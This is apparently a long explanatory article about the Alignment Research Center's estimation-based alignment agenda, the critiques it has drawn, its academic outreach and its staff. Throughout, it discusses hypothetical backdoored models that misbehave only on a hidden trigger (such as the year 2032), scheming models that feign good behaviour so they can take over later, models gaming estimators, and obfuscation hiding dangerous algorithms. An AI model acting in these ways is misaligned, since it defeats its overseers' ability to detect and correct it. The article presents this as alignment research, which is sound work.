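His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training can reconstruct the whole network, but running it means repeating all the training. Longer programs might produce the same network faster, so the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. Nobody has shown how to write such a series for a real network or how an estimator would use it.

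The inputs pose a different problem, because nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Winer thinks estimators can still beat sampling if researchers know roughly what family the input distribution belongs to. Suppose they know the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but not where its centre is. The centre is in fact 0, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 3, which happens 0.135% of the time.

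If the researchers counted the failures in 1,000 sample inputs, they would expect to find one or two, and the typical error in the estimated rate would be about 0.12 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. If they instead used the samples to estimate the centre of the curve, then calculated the failure rate from the curve, the typical error would be about 0.014 points. The improvement depends entirely on knowing the shape of the curve, including its tail, where all the failures are. ARC has spent very little time on such problems, and Winer says they still need too much background to hand to outside academics.

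ARC can learn about inputs from samples without breaking its own rule, so long as it treats only the source of the data, and not the model, as a black box. Winer argues that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world's data in this way unless someone has deliberately poisoned it.

The estimator also needs a definition of the event whose probability it estimates. Hilton said in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that solving the formal problem would still leave open how to define a catastrophe. In Winer's plan, the corresponding object is a mathematical function, possibly far too slow to use, that scores the model's outputs or the resulting state of the world. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

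Training against the estimate adds a further risk, because a model could lower its score by exploiting the estimator's mistakes instead of becoming safer. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that games behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation too. Christiano replied that a model with bad intentions can behave exactly like a good one during training, so no score based on that behaviour can tell them apart. A mechanistic score depends on how the model computes its answers, and can penalise computation that would lead to bad behaviour later. That is a good reason to want such a score, but it doesn't show that the estimator would stay reliable after long training against it.

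The last step in the table is closest to the original diamond problem. If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) understood why a model usually gets good results, it might recognise a case where the model got one in another way, such as by tampering with the camera. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this idea in an informal account of ARC's approach at the time. Winer now writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and that it is mostly on hold.

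The three challenges in an earlier version of ARC's plan, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, were to define explanations, to find them, and to check whether a particular behaviour happened because of a given explanation. Christiano expected significant progress on the first and third within six months and thought that finding explanations was the main technical risk. ARC has since made most of its visible progress on estimation, and the third challenge, the check that would expose a tampered camera, has become optional.

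Reorganising ARC's work around the matching sampling principle made it easier to start. A visitor recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC's earlier problem, eliciting latent knowledge, made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. The new principle gave newcomers a problem they could test, but one less directly connected to getting honest answers.

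### From the worst case to the average case

In its early years, the Alignment Research Center was unsatisfied with any algorithm that had a plausible way to fail. The version of the matching sampling principle that it has studied most requires only good average accuracy over random networks. An estimator can meet this standard and still fail badly on every trained network, because trained networks are a tiny and very unusual share of all possible networks.

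Winer hopes that advice will close the gap by turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. For example, a method designed for fair coins will do badly on a list of a million flips of which 90% are heads. Given the advice that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same list is typical, and a method for typical lists works again. Similarly, a trained network's weights might be unusual for random draws from a bell curve but typical of some other distribution. A single number specifies the distribution for a coin, but no one knows what the distribution for a language model would look like.

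Christiano wrote under *Returning to ARC* that his team at ARC would still test a proposed training method against adversarial cases, such as a scheming model that aims for a low loss so that it can take over later. The average-case results are for an earlier stage of the work and don't guarantee anything about such a model.

Outsiders can easily misread ARC's goals. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists ARC's target as "Worst Case" and says that success should allow alignment methods that people can read and that have worst-case certificates. The certificates are at most a long-term hope. Human readability is not even a long-term hope, since ARC expects its explanations to be mathematical objects far too large for anyone to understand.

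Cryptography gives ARC a particular reason to worry about trained networks. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code beyond the program's output for each input. If a network's weights could hide its algorithm in this way, then in the worst case no analysis of the finished weights would reveal that the algorithm was dangerous.

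ARC proposes to watch a model's training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Suppose the model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer. The estimator's advice would then include the same fact, so a plan that relied on the chemicals would raise the estimated risk even if no person knew about the damage. Winer accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is honest by construction.

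The problem offered to theorists therefore has different inputs from the one in ARC's alignment plan. Contestants in ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge get random weights, which contain no hidden behavior, whereas an alignment method would need a trained network's history. It would also need an AI company's cooperation from the start of training. If the company built its next system on an old base model, ARC would have missed most of the training, and David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, thinks ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

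### Doubts from a former researcher

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plan. He published his reasons that spring in a series of posts. The first, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), covers the difficulty of finding explanations. ARC had supported the writing, and in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* it recommended the posts to readers.

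He had volunteered to explain the plan to the public more than a year earlier, but could never describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He warned that he might still be misrepresenting them. He had worked on the plan full-time for 15 months and was still unsure what it was, so a complexity theorist reading a hiring post had little chance of judging it.

His biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear together in its training data, and the full reason involves an election and the history behind it. An explanation of the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact. But if ARC may accept brute facts, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as one, which is what a deceptive model would make people believe.

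In 2025 ARC hoped that an algorithm could search for explanations within a limited computing budget, using a scoring rule to direct it to the important ones. Matolcsi saw no way to write such a rule. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A rule that rewards deep explanations might lead the search to rediscover gravity and use up its budget before it reached any deception by the model. The search should explain only what the model itself "knows", but Matolcsi never understood how to define that.

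A researcher at ARC replied at the time that the strongest argument for the work didn't depend on the full plan. The researcher said a formal theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete interpretation of a network would be. After Matolcsi pressed the point, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

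Christiano gave a bolder answer in the same discussion after his return in 2026. ARC had once considered treating some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts, and he agreed that this was "scary". ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to estimate how much less often a chess program beats a given opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing many games. ARC would accept brute facts only where the data comes from an unknown source.

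He also thought ARC no longer needed a rule for dividing up the budget. For a network with a trillion parameters, he wants a single explanation of about the same size, built up during training, that helps answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself. The explanation would leave out the many details that have no structure behind them, but the estimator would capture more of these as its computing time increased.

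For the remaining brute facts about the data, Christiano would choose the simplest set from which ARC could derive the model's performance. This preference for simple facts would allow "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" but rule out "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself because nobody can state it without describing the model. He hasn't tested this, but argues that it can wait until ARC can explain networks in closed settings such as a Python interpreter.

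This reply makes ARC's claims much easier to test, because ARC can no longer blame a failure on some fact about the outside world. It also makes them more demanding, as Christiano acknowledges. The requirement that mechanistic estimates always beat sampling already looks too strong, because an OpenAI model found a counterexample, though matching sampling remains possible. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly.

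Matolcsi also examined a shortcut that ARC used for much of its theory in 2024. ARC assumed it had a catastrophe detector, perhaps a weaker but trusted model that could classify any action correctly if it ran for a very long time. If a second network generated the inputs from random numbers, the probability of a catastrophe would be a purely mathematical quantity, which a theorist could try to estimate without knowing what counted as a catastrophe.

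He didn't think this avoided the difficulty. The network that generates the inputs learns from real data, so ARC would have to explain that network too, including the brute facts. A model that searches the web or talks to people also isn't a closed computation. ARC also had no plan for tracing the detector's output back to the parts of the model that mattered. The researcher who had replied for ARC agreed that the fully formal version was not an especially compelling application.

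A detector would also be of limited use against a model that waits for a rare signal before misbehaving, such as the prime factors of a number that nobody can yet factor. Any distribution of inputs that people can write down today gives those factors a tiny probability, so the estimated risk is tiny too, and training to reduce it would barely affect the model. ARC's researcher named this problem, of estimates being "lost in the noise", as one of the biggest objections.

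Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at roughly zero and said his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He admitted that his figure might sound overconfident. He still thought the research could produce a useful technique. He also thought people shouldn't think less of ARC for having an ambitious plan when most interpretability researchers had none.

### A critic who changed his mind

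Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, had a more basic objection, which he later withdrew. After a work trial of about three months at ARC in 2024, he thought its central idea was a trick. ARC wanted one formal language for both statistical arguments and proofs, but at the time he saw these as separate subjects that sometimes meet, as he explained in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (Vaintrob, 2025). He wrote that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but this doesn't mean that a single theory combines chemistry and information.

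The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson changed his mind when he learned in a conversation what the no-coincidence principle was for. If every surprising property of a circuit has a reason, a theory of circuits must cover every kind of reason.

The reason for a circuit's output may be statistical. If one output bit depends on only three input bits, there are eight cases, so the chance that this bit is always 0 is 1 in 256, which is not very surprising. The reason may also be logical, as when a circuit outputs 0 unless it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Vaintrob wrote. Nobody can fully explain that circuit's output without knowing that the hypothesis is true. A complete set of reasons therefore requires both statistics and proofs, a combination that Vaintrob had thought made no sense.

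He still expected the principle to fail in its most general form. Some true statements have no proof, and encryption can give a circuit a surprising property for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. He thought ARC should worry less about these extreme cases and look for interesting results about particular systems. ARC has since published estimators for random networks, which are closer to what he recommended.

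Vaintrob also criticised how ARC introduced the subject. He called its twin primes example largely a "red herring", especially for mathematicians, who know that the deep results about primes don't combine statistics and logic in the way ARC has in mind. It was the main example in the 2022 paper, so ARC was introducing its work to mathematicians with something that could put them off. Vaintrob blamed himself for missing a basic idea that he had spent three months trying to find, but he also suggested that ARC take more care with its messaging.

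### Intentions that are not in the weights

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubted that even perfect explanations would be enough. The commenter argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result. Judging whether an employee followed a manager's intentions requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether there was time to ask. None of these facts is in the employee's brain alone, just as the equivalent facts about an AI system aren't in its weights.

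A complete explanation of the network would include every distinction in its computation, but wouldn't show which ones mattered to anybody. The commenter accepted that ARC's methods could give strong assurance about limited properties, such as whether a system had read data it shouldn't have or taken an irreversible action without asking. But someone would first have to choose those properties, and the commenter thought this choice was most of the difficulty.

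Christiano came closest to an answer in his replies to other readers. ARC is starting with computations, where questions have exact meanings. It plans to move on to things people can observe, and only then to hidden facts such as whether a diamond is really there. He would try to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations. He said he had some ideas about why this should work, but called them "far from a complete story".

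In the meantime, he would replace questions about motives with questions about results. An explanation of a chess program would never reveal that the program wasn't trying to win, but the estimated chance of a win would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. Similarly, ARC could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

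This fails if the model can take over without leaving anything for the investigators to notice. Christiano proposed asking instead about a hypothetical investigation in which people shut down all the AI systems at the most incriminating moment. He thought reliable answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but still be far from bulletproof.

Winer's answer is stronger for takeovers than for ordinary requests, because investigators can agree that people have lost control of a data centre but may never agree on what a manager really wanted. For ordinary requests, he favours an AI system that acts on the user's current preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. The system would have to improve the world as judged by the user later, without manipulating that judgement. He regards this as a real technical problem, and ARC has done very little work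 on it.

### Christiano's two bets

The plan also depends on Christiano's two bets, that good explanations exist and that ARC can find them efficiently. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes an experiment in which someone gives GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems and it solves most of them. Researchers in physics and mathematics have eventually explained nearly every surprising result as clear as this one, but nobody can predict GPT-5.6's success rate by analysing how the model works.

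He thinks the first bet is very likely to be right, but Matolcsi had pointed to an awkward case from ordinary mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size divisible by four, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture was false or that everybody had missed a simple reason for it. Matolcsi thought this was an odd thing for an alignment plan to depend on.

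The Alignment Research Center argued for the second bet, which Christiano gives less than even odds, in the earlier version of its plan. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, a blind search for the explanation should take no longer than a blind search for the model. The center hopes that training, a much better search method, could find both.

An explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the reason for a pattern in its statistics might be a particular arrangement of 250 cells. But the arrangement can affect the statistics only if it often arises by chance during the simulation, so a search that tries random arrangements with the same amount of computation should also find it. Christiano found it plausible that finding explanations never takes more computation than finding and running the model, but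 he had no strong argument for this in the worst case.

One reader thought this sounded like a bet on P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly find any answer it can quickly check. Christiano replied that ARC might well fail, but that its bet wasn't really related to P = NP. ARC's bet is narrower because it concerns only behaviour that some training process has already found using a known amount of computation. The evidence so far is not encouraging, since ARC has yet to explain all the small networks in AlgZoo. Christiano says that doing so would be a huge milestone.

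Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real data, and to get estimates from those explanations that answer questions sampling can't. These goals don't include deciding what a model should do, which is a step in Winer's plan. Christiano is still convinced that achieving them all would transform alignment and greatly reduce the risk of losing control.

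He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI, but that a takeover happens anyway because companies apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since new theory would do little to fix careless use of existing methods.

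The technical bet is now specific enough to test, so he thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his return, by the summer of 2027. A theorist hired in the next round could see the main idea fail within months of starting.

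## Talks, visits and collaborations with academics

In August 2026, Christiano gave his odds on two bets to readers who already worried about AI. At the end of that month he presented the same bets to mathematicians in Los Angeles, this time starting with a conjecture and ending with AI safety.

### A workshop at UCLA

UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) held a workshop on interpretability from 31 August to 4 September. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, organised it with Been Kim of Google DeepMind, Marina Meila of the University of Waterloo and Alexander Oldenziel of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. According to IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), they wanted mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists to meet researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction, so people with the training ARC looks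 for would attend whether or not they cared about alignment. ARC was a guest and had a minor role at first. IPAM's poster, revised on 29 May, listed Hilton among twelve speakers but not Christiano, who hadn't yet returned to ARC.

The organisers warned that human bias can mislead researchers about how well interpretability methods work. Even an untrained network can yield explanations that look compelling but are worthless. This warning suited ARC, which scores an explanation by the accuracy of the estimate it leads to rather than by how convincing it looks.

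In *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) promised to formalise the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation, then present early work on simple systems. He would next use the history of mathematics to argue that explanations may also be efficient to find. He would turn to alignment only at the end, and he thought explaining complex behaviour in neural networks would be "one of the most important contributions mathematics could make to AI safety".

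Christiano had sketched the historical argument in *Returning to ARC*. Simulated billiard balls might collect on one side of the table instead of spreading evenly as expected, or a search algorithm that should work 1% of the time might work 99% of the time. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of such surprises and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, so he hopes it can also find the explanations.

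A mathematician could object that people remember the surprises they explained better than the ones they gave up on. The historical examples also involve fairly small objects, and it's hard to know how much more work an explanation would take for a network with trillions of parameters.

The abstract for the mathematicians gave no odds, although Christiano rates the second bet at less than even. It also left out a qualification from Christiano's footnote for AI safety readers, that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, with a bit of effort left for fundamentally new methods. Christiano ranked the result only against other things mathematics could do for AI safety, and only on the condition that somebody achieves it, but someone who had read only the abstract might conclude that alignment as a whole depended on it.

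On the same day, Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, presented the small trained networks that ARC had released as AlgZoo. He began by asking what it would mean to understand a frontier model's computation completely, then turned to models with dozens or hundreds of parameters. As a practical target, he proposed matching sampling at estimating a model's loss, its average error on the task. A mathematician can print all 432 parameters of ARC's unexplained network on one page and still not know why it works, which makes it a good puzzle even for someone who has never thought about AI risk. Hilton did not mention deception or catastrophe in his abstract.

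ARC also had competition for its audience's attention. In *Interpretability*, Batson (2026) offered mathematicians open problems from his team at Anthropic. He compared untrained networks to physical systems, which researchers can model with field theory and random matrices, and trained networks to biological systems, which are full of accidents of evolution. On that comparison, ARC's theorem about wide random networks covers the physical kind, and ARC has yet to explain the biological kind. ARC partly agrees with Batson. It wants to follow a network through training because the finished weights may not show how they came about.

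A day later, Tegmark (2026), in *Neural network interpretability*, proposed that AI systems should export the algorithms they have learned as formally verified code. Three years earlier, Christiano (2023), in *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*, had told a workshop on language models at the Simons Institute, Berkeley's centre for theoretical computer science, that formal proofs about such models seemed "far out of reach both in theory and practice". He also thought that the informal understanding from mechanistic interpretability was hard to evaluate and might not scale. ARC offered something in between, an explanation that was formal but much weaker than a proof.

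The two proposals are compatible, because Tegmark would prove things about exported code and Christiano was talking about proofs for the network itself. In 2023, two months into a hiring round, Christiano was asking theorists to accept less than a proof, but by 2026 he was pitching them a conjecture about all of computation.

Tao closed the workshop with *Reflections on the workshop* (Tao, 2026). In the abstract, he promised thoughts on the event and "some personal thoughts", but didn't mention ARC or any other speaker. Helping to organise a broad workshop doesn't mean he endorsed Christiano's argument. The most detailed written responses to ARC from mathematicians are still those by Becker-Kahn and Vaintrob, both of which predate the workshop. Vaintrob, by then at the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, was one of the twelve speakers on the May poster.

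### The same research for alignment researchers

Hilton had presented ARC's work quite differently in *Low probability estimation*, a talk to AI safety researchers that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published in October 2025. He started with the danger, describing a model that reads the documents it receives and privately checks whether the year is 2032. The model behaves perfectly unless it is 2032, in which case it does something completely different.

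Testers could try to trigger the bad behaviour by changing the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might notice other details that didn't fit. Hilton suggested randomising the details that testers can't get right, such as the president's name. They would then need a distribution that contains some convincing forgeries, rather than a single convincing one, and could use it in the way Christiano had described to Becker-Kahn.

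He also reported experiments that Gabe Wu had worked on while visiting ARC. They used language models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters in all. A harmless event stood in for the catastrophe: the model's top prediction for the next word was a particular randomly chosen token, such as "tree". Each estimation method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, but the events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers ran the models a billion times to find the correct probabilities.

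Quadratic logit decomposition, ARC's best method that used the model's internals, split the last hidden layer's activity on each run into two parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent. A thousand runs would give a million combinations, but a sorting trick kept the amount of computation from growing as fast as the number of combinations.

The competing methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. An input that becomes 100 times as likely counts for a hundredth as much each time it is drawn.

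Importance sampling performed best, followed by ARC's method, which was clearly better than plain sampling. Hilton told the audience this and said ARC had gone back to simpler networks because it still had theoretical reasons to expect that methods using a model's internals would eventually do better. One listener asked what was white-box about a method that seemed to use only the model's outputs. Hilton replied that it worked on the final hidden layer, but he accepted that the distinction was "a little bit arbitrary" and hoped that later methods would use the intermediate layers much more.

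Another listener thought real disasters would involve a longer, more interactive process than one bad input. Hilton agreed that ARC would have to handle a model that produces many outputs, runs Python programs and reads the results. He said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

The quantity to be estimated also changed with the audience. In 2025 Hilton focused on probabilities too small for sampling to detect, for which alignment researchers might need another method. Sampling already measures the loss in his UCLA abstract well, and the challenge is to match it with a different method. This problem is cleaner because anyone can check the answer, but it is less directly related to ARC's reason for wanting it solved.

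### From a pizza dinner to Berkeley

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a visitor's December 2025 account of a more personal approach. The writer, identified only by the handle "eregis", mentions doctoral work and a background in statistical physics, and was evidently living in or near New Haven.

It began when the visitor talked with Michael Winer at a workshop on AI and physics at the City University of New York. Winer was then a postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was also officially affiliated with ARC. They had acquaintances in common, and the visitor later realised that they had spoken on the phone years before, when the visitor was applying to doctoral programmes.

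Soon afterwards Winer gave a talk at Yale about his work with ARC. The future ARC visitor took him out for pizza, and they talked about physics, machine learning and philosophy. At the end of the evening Winer invited the visitor to come to ARC if ever free, and the visitor went for two weeks.

ARC's staff gave the visitor small projects that would contribute to their research and suit someone trained in statistical physics. The visitor found the problems "astonishingly concrete" and compared ARC to an academic computer science lab, with regular meetings about whatever was holding up a project. Arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard took up much of a typical day.

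The visitor learned the rest from people at Constellation, the shared office where ARC works, which housed fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations. The visitor made a point of sitting at different tables at meals. One of the other groups, Eleos AI, studies how people should treat AI models that might be sentient. ARC had suggested in its 2023 hiring post that newcomers would pick up alignment from neighbours in this way.

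The visitor had already known about ARC since its founding and had followed AI safety research until 2022, when doctoral work took over. Winer's invitation revived that interest, and Winer, also a physicist, could discuss the research in terms they both knew. MATS's *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)* describes his field as the study of how complex behaviour can arise from many objects that obey simple rules, with examples ranging from magnetism to a good score on a science test for language models.

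The visitor could explain afterwards why ARC wants estimates of very small probabilities, and compared the idea to bridge building, where engineers need physical reasons to expect a bridge to stand as well as a record of bridges that haven't fallen. The account doesn't mention, perhaps for lack of space, that ARC had no such estimates for trained networks of a realistic size. This was the most important caveat for readers considering a job at ARC, and the piece ends by encouraging people to apply.

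One happy guest's account can show that ARC recruits in this way and roughly what a short visit is like, but not how many physicists heard a similar talk and did nothing, or whether the two weeks produced any results. Vaintrob stayed for about three months in 2024 and liked his colleagues just as much, yet *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* records that he left without accepting the basic idea. Matolcsi became very sceptical after 15 months. People whose confidence grows are likely to take a job at ARC and have less reason to publish an essay about it, so these cases are weak evidence that enthusiasm wears off with exposure.

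At least one academic made the first contact with ARC. In *AI chased me from academia*, the writer describes feeling that superhuman AI threatened the job that gave their life meaning. The writer did not want to campaign politically, didn't know where to begin on the technical problem, and phoned a friend who worked at ARC.

### Problems that academics can take home

Winer has a more systematic plan for academics who won't move to Berkeley. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, where he speaks only for himself, he proposes giving each academic community a class of functions it already understands well. The task is always to estimate a function's average output more efficiently than sampling does. Many people can work on such problems in parallel, and Winer says ARC still learns something important from every new kind of function.

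A function class is a family of functions with the same form but different numbers in them. For example, a function might have 100 variables, each +1 or −1. It multiplies every variable by every variable, including itself, and adds up the 10,000 products, each weighted by its own random coefficient from a standard bell curve. What is the average of this sum over all settings of the variables?

The sum typically varies by about 100 from one setting to another, so averaging even 10,000 samples would leave an error of about 1. But the product of two different variables is +1 as often as −1, so it averages zero, and the square of a variable is always 1. The average is therefore exactly the total of the 100 coefficients of the squared variables, so anyone who knows such sums can find it with 99 additions.

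It's harder to estimate how often the sum is positive. A bell curve gives a decent first estimate, but sampling gets more accurate with more samples, so an estimator needs finer and finer corrections to match it. Experience with the subject helps here, because physicists study the same sum as the energy of a spin glass, a model of a magnet whose parts pull on one another with random strengths, and they have many techniques for working out how a typical one behaves.

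Average-case guarantees make this division of labour possible. The coefficients come from a stated distribution, so the estimator can do badly on a few sets of them. If an adversary chose the coefficients, there might be a hidden pattern in them, and the estimator would need advice describing it. ARC hasn't settled what form this advice should take, so it couldn't send an academic a complete statement of the worst-case problem.

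Even the average-case version isn't quite self-contained, because the estimator has to be mechanistic. When a listener asked about this in 2025, Hilton said that ARC could confidently classify most examples but couldn't yet define "mechanistic" in a way that anyone else could check. An academic who invents a fast estimator may therefore have to ask ARC whether it counts as mechanistic.

Winer says that two parts of the plan currently require too much background to share. One is how to deal with real data, whose distribution nobody can write down. He thinks that with some work ARC could separate out self-contained pieces of this problem for academics. Over a few months, ARC had already gone from not knowing how to approach it to having a series of bounded questions that nobody had got round to.

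The other is what an AI system should be aligned to. Working on this productively requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of alignment research, and Winer thinks few people have both. He doesn't yet count himself among them but hopes to learn enough to start soon. The academics would thus work on the mathematics that depends least on alignment, while ARC kept this question for itself.

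### Collaborators outside the staff

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed four research collaborators alongside its five full-time researchers. They were Winer, the theoretical computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Scott Aaronson, and Mark Xu, who had helped write ARC's first hiring post. The list doesn't describe their work, and the title "research collaborator" covers very different relationships with ARC, since Xu was an early member of staff.

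Winer's contribution is the easiest to trace. He recruited a visitor and wrote his own account of the research plan. In a post on its blog, the Alignment Research Center credits him with joint work with Christiano and three of the full-time researchers. It also thanks others who had only commented on the post.

Aaronson and Christiano co-wrote a 2012 paper about quantum money, long before ARC existed. Aaronson was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin when Filan (2023) interviewed him, and was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. His best-documented contribution to ARC is a conversation in April 2025 that changed Vaintrob's mind about ARC's central idea.

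Several ARC researchers had already told Vaintrob about the no-coincidence principle during his trial, and he thinks Christiano had also given him the formal setting that ARC later published. None of it made sense to him at the time, and he left suspecting that "these very smart people are high on their own supply". Aaronson later explained the basic parts again, and Vaintrob understood them.

Vaintrob wasn't sure why. He and Aaronson shared an academic and mathematical language, which might have cleared up his confusion. He admitted that the other explanation was more embarrassing: he had always respected Aaronson and wouldn't expect him to hold silly views. He thought it was probably both.

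## Who joined ARC and what they had studied

Aaronson has helped ARC from outside. Most of the researchers who joined its theory team were early in their careers, and only one had clearly specialised in complexity theory.

At least nine people, including Christiano, have held such posts since 2021. Few of them give an exact start date, so the table orders them by the earliest date they are known to have been at ARC in any role.

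| Researcher | Field of training | Highest degree | Previous post | Route into ARC | Departure or latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Theoretical computer science | PhD, Berkeley, 2017 | OpenAI | Founder, April 2021 | In government from April 2024, back as executive director in summer 2026 |
| Mark Xu | Not stated | Not stated | Alignment research at MIRI | On staff by December 2021 | Outside collaborator by January 2026 |
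| Eric Neyman | Theoretical computer science | PhD, Columbia, 2024 | Doctoral student | Intern in 2022, later on staff | Gone by September 2026 |
| Victor Lecomte | Computational complexity | PhD, Stanford, 2025 | Doctoral student | Visitor in summer 2022, later on staff | On staff |
| Jacob Hilton | Set theory | PhD, Leeds | OpenAI | On staff by June 2023 | On staff, vice-president of research |
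| David Matolcsi | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On staff from October 2023 | Left in January 2025 |
| Michael Winer | Statistical physics | PhD, Maryland, 2024 | Postdoctoral researcher, Institute for Advanced Study | Outside collaborator in 2025, later full-time | On staff |
| George Robinson | Algebraic number theory | Master's, Cambridge; began an Oxford doctorate in 2019 | Doctoral student | At ARC by January 2026 | Gone by September 2026 |
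| Wilson Wu | Not stated | Not stated | University of Colorado Boulder; MATS fellow | At ARC by May 2026 | On staff |

### From one researcher to five

Xu was Christiano's only research colleague in December 2021. The Alignment Research Center later closed its hiring round for early 2022 but kept accepting applications. Even so, it had only three permanent theorists in June 2023: Christiano, Xu and Hilton.

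In January 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers. They were probably Hilton, Neyman, Lecomte, Robinson and Wu, because a MATS fellowship listing named those five and, like ARC's list, described Winer as a research collaborator. ARC still had five in September, but Christiano and Winer had replaced Neyman and Robinson.

Some copies of that September team page are dated December 2025, which must be too early. The page lists Christiano as executive director, but in June 2026 MATS still had a profile in which he wrote that he "previously ran" ARC. The page also lists Winer as a full-time researcher, but in January he was a collaborator. Another copy is dated 20 September 2026, which fits both facts.

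Half of the eight people who joined Christiano had left their full-time posts by then. Of the three permanent theorists in June 2023, only Hilton was on the full-time staff in January 2026. This turnover hurts ARC because newcomers have to learn from their colleagues which vague problems are worth making precise.

### One complexity theorist

Lecomte worked mainly on circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that no circuit below a certain size can do a given job. For example, four AND and OR gates can compute the majority vote of three people, and a proof that three such gates can't would be a lower bound.

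This was close to ARC's own subject, since ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is also about circuits. As a doctoral student, Lecomte wrote *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* with Christiano, Hilton and Xu, and presented it in 2025 at ITCS, a conference for theoretical computer scientists. A complexity theorist could therefore work on ARC's questions and still publish for other theorists.

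Neyman is the closest to a second complexity theorist. He studied theoretical computer science at Columbia under Tim Roughgarden and specialised in mechanism design, the design of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead selfish participants to a good result. He also co-wrote a 2019 paper on how much information two bidders must exchange to divide up goods well, which is a question in complexity theory.

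Hilton and Robinson are pure mathematicians, and Winer is a physicist. Robinson worked at Oxford under Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and was interested in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other areas of mathematics. ARC and MATS do not say what Xu, Wu and Matolcsi studied. Complexity theorists were not a majority of the eight recruits, because even if all three had trained in complexity theory, they and Lecomte would make up only half. At least two of the eight came from theoretical computer science, or at least three of nine counting Christiano.

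No one on the list was an established professor. Neyman, Lecomte and Robinson came from doctoral programmes, and Winer had held one postdoctoral post. Winer's *Curriculum Vitae* lists 18 publications, a $150,000 first prize in a national science competition for high school students, and a silver medal from the International Physics Olympiad.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* contains ARC's best theorem so far. Its joint first authors, Wu, Lecomte, Winer and Robinson, had worked on interpretability, complexity theory, physics and number theory.

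Parts of the method would have been familiar to several of them. The paper's target is what physicists call a "quenched" average, in which the weights stay fixed, whereas an "annealed" average also runs over the choice of weights. The algorithm handles each layer's nonlinear step with Hermite polynomials, which do for bell-curve inputs roughly what Fourier analysis does for strings of bits. One of Lecomte's earlier papers was about Fourier analysis.

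### Who already knew about AI safety

At least three of the eight had worked on AI safety or closely related problems before ARC. Xu had done alignment research at MIRI with guidance from Evan Hubinger, and the two wrote together about "myopic" agents, which care only about their immediate reward. According to MATS, Hilton had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback and on interpretability.

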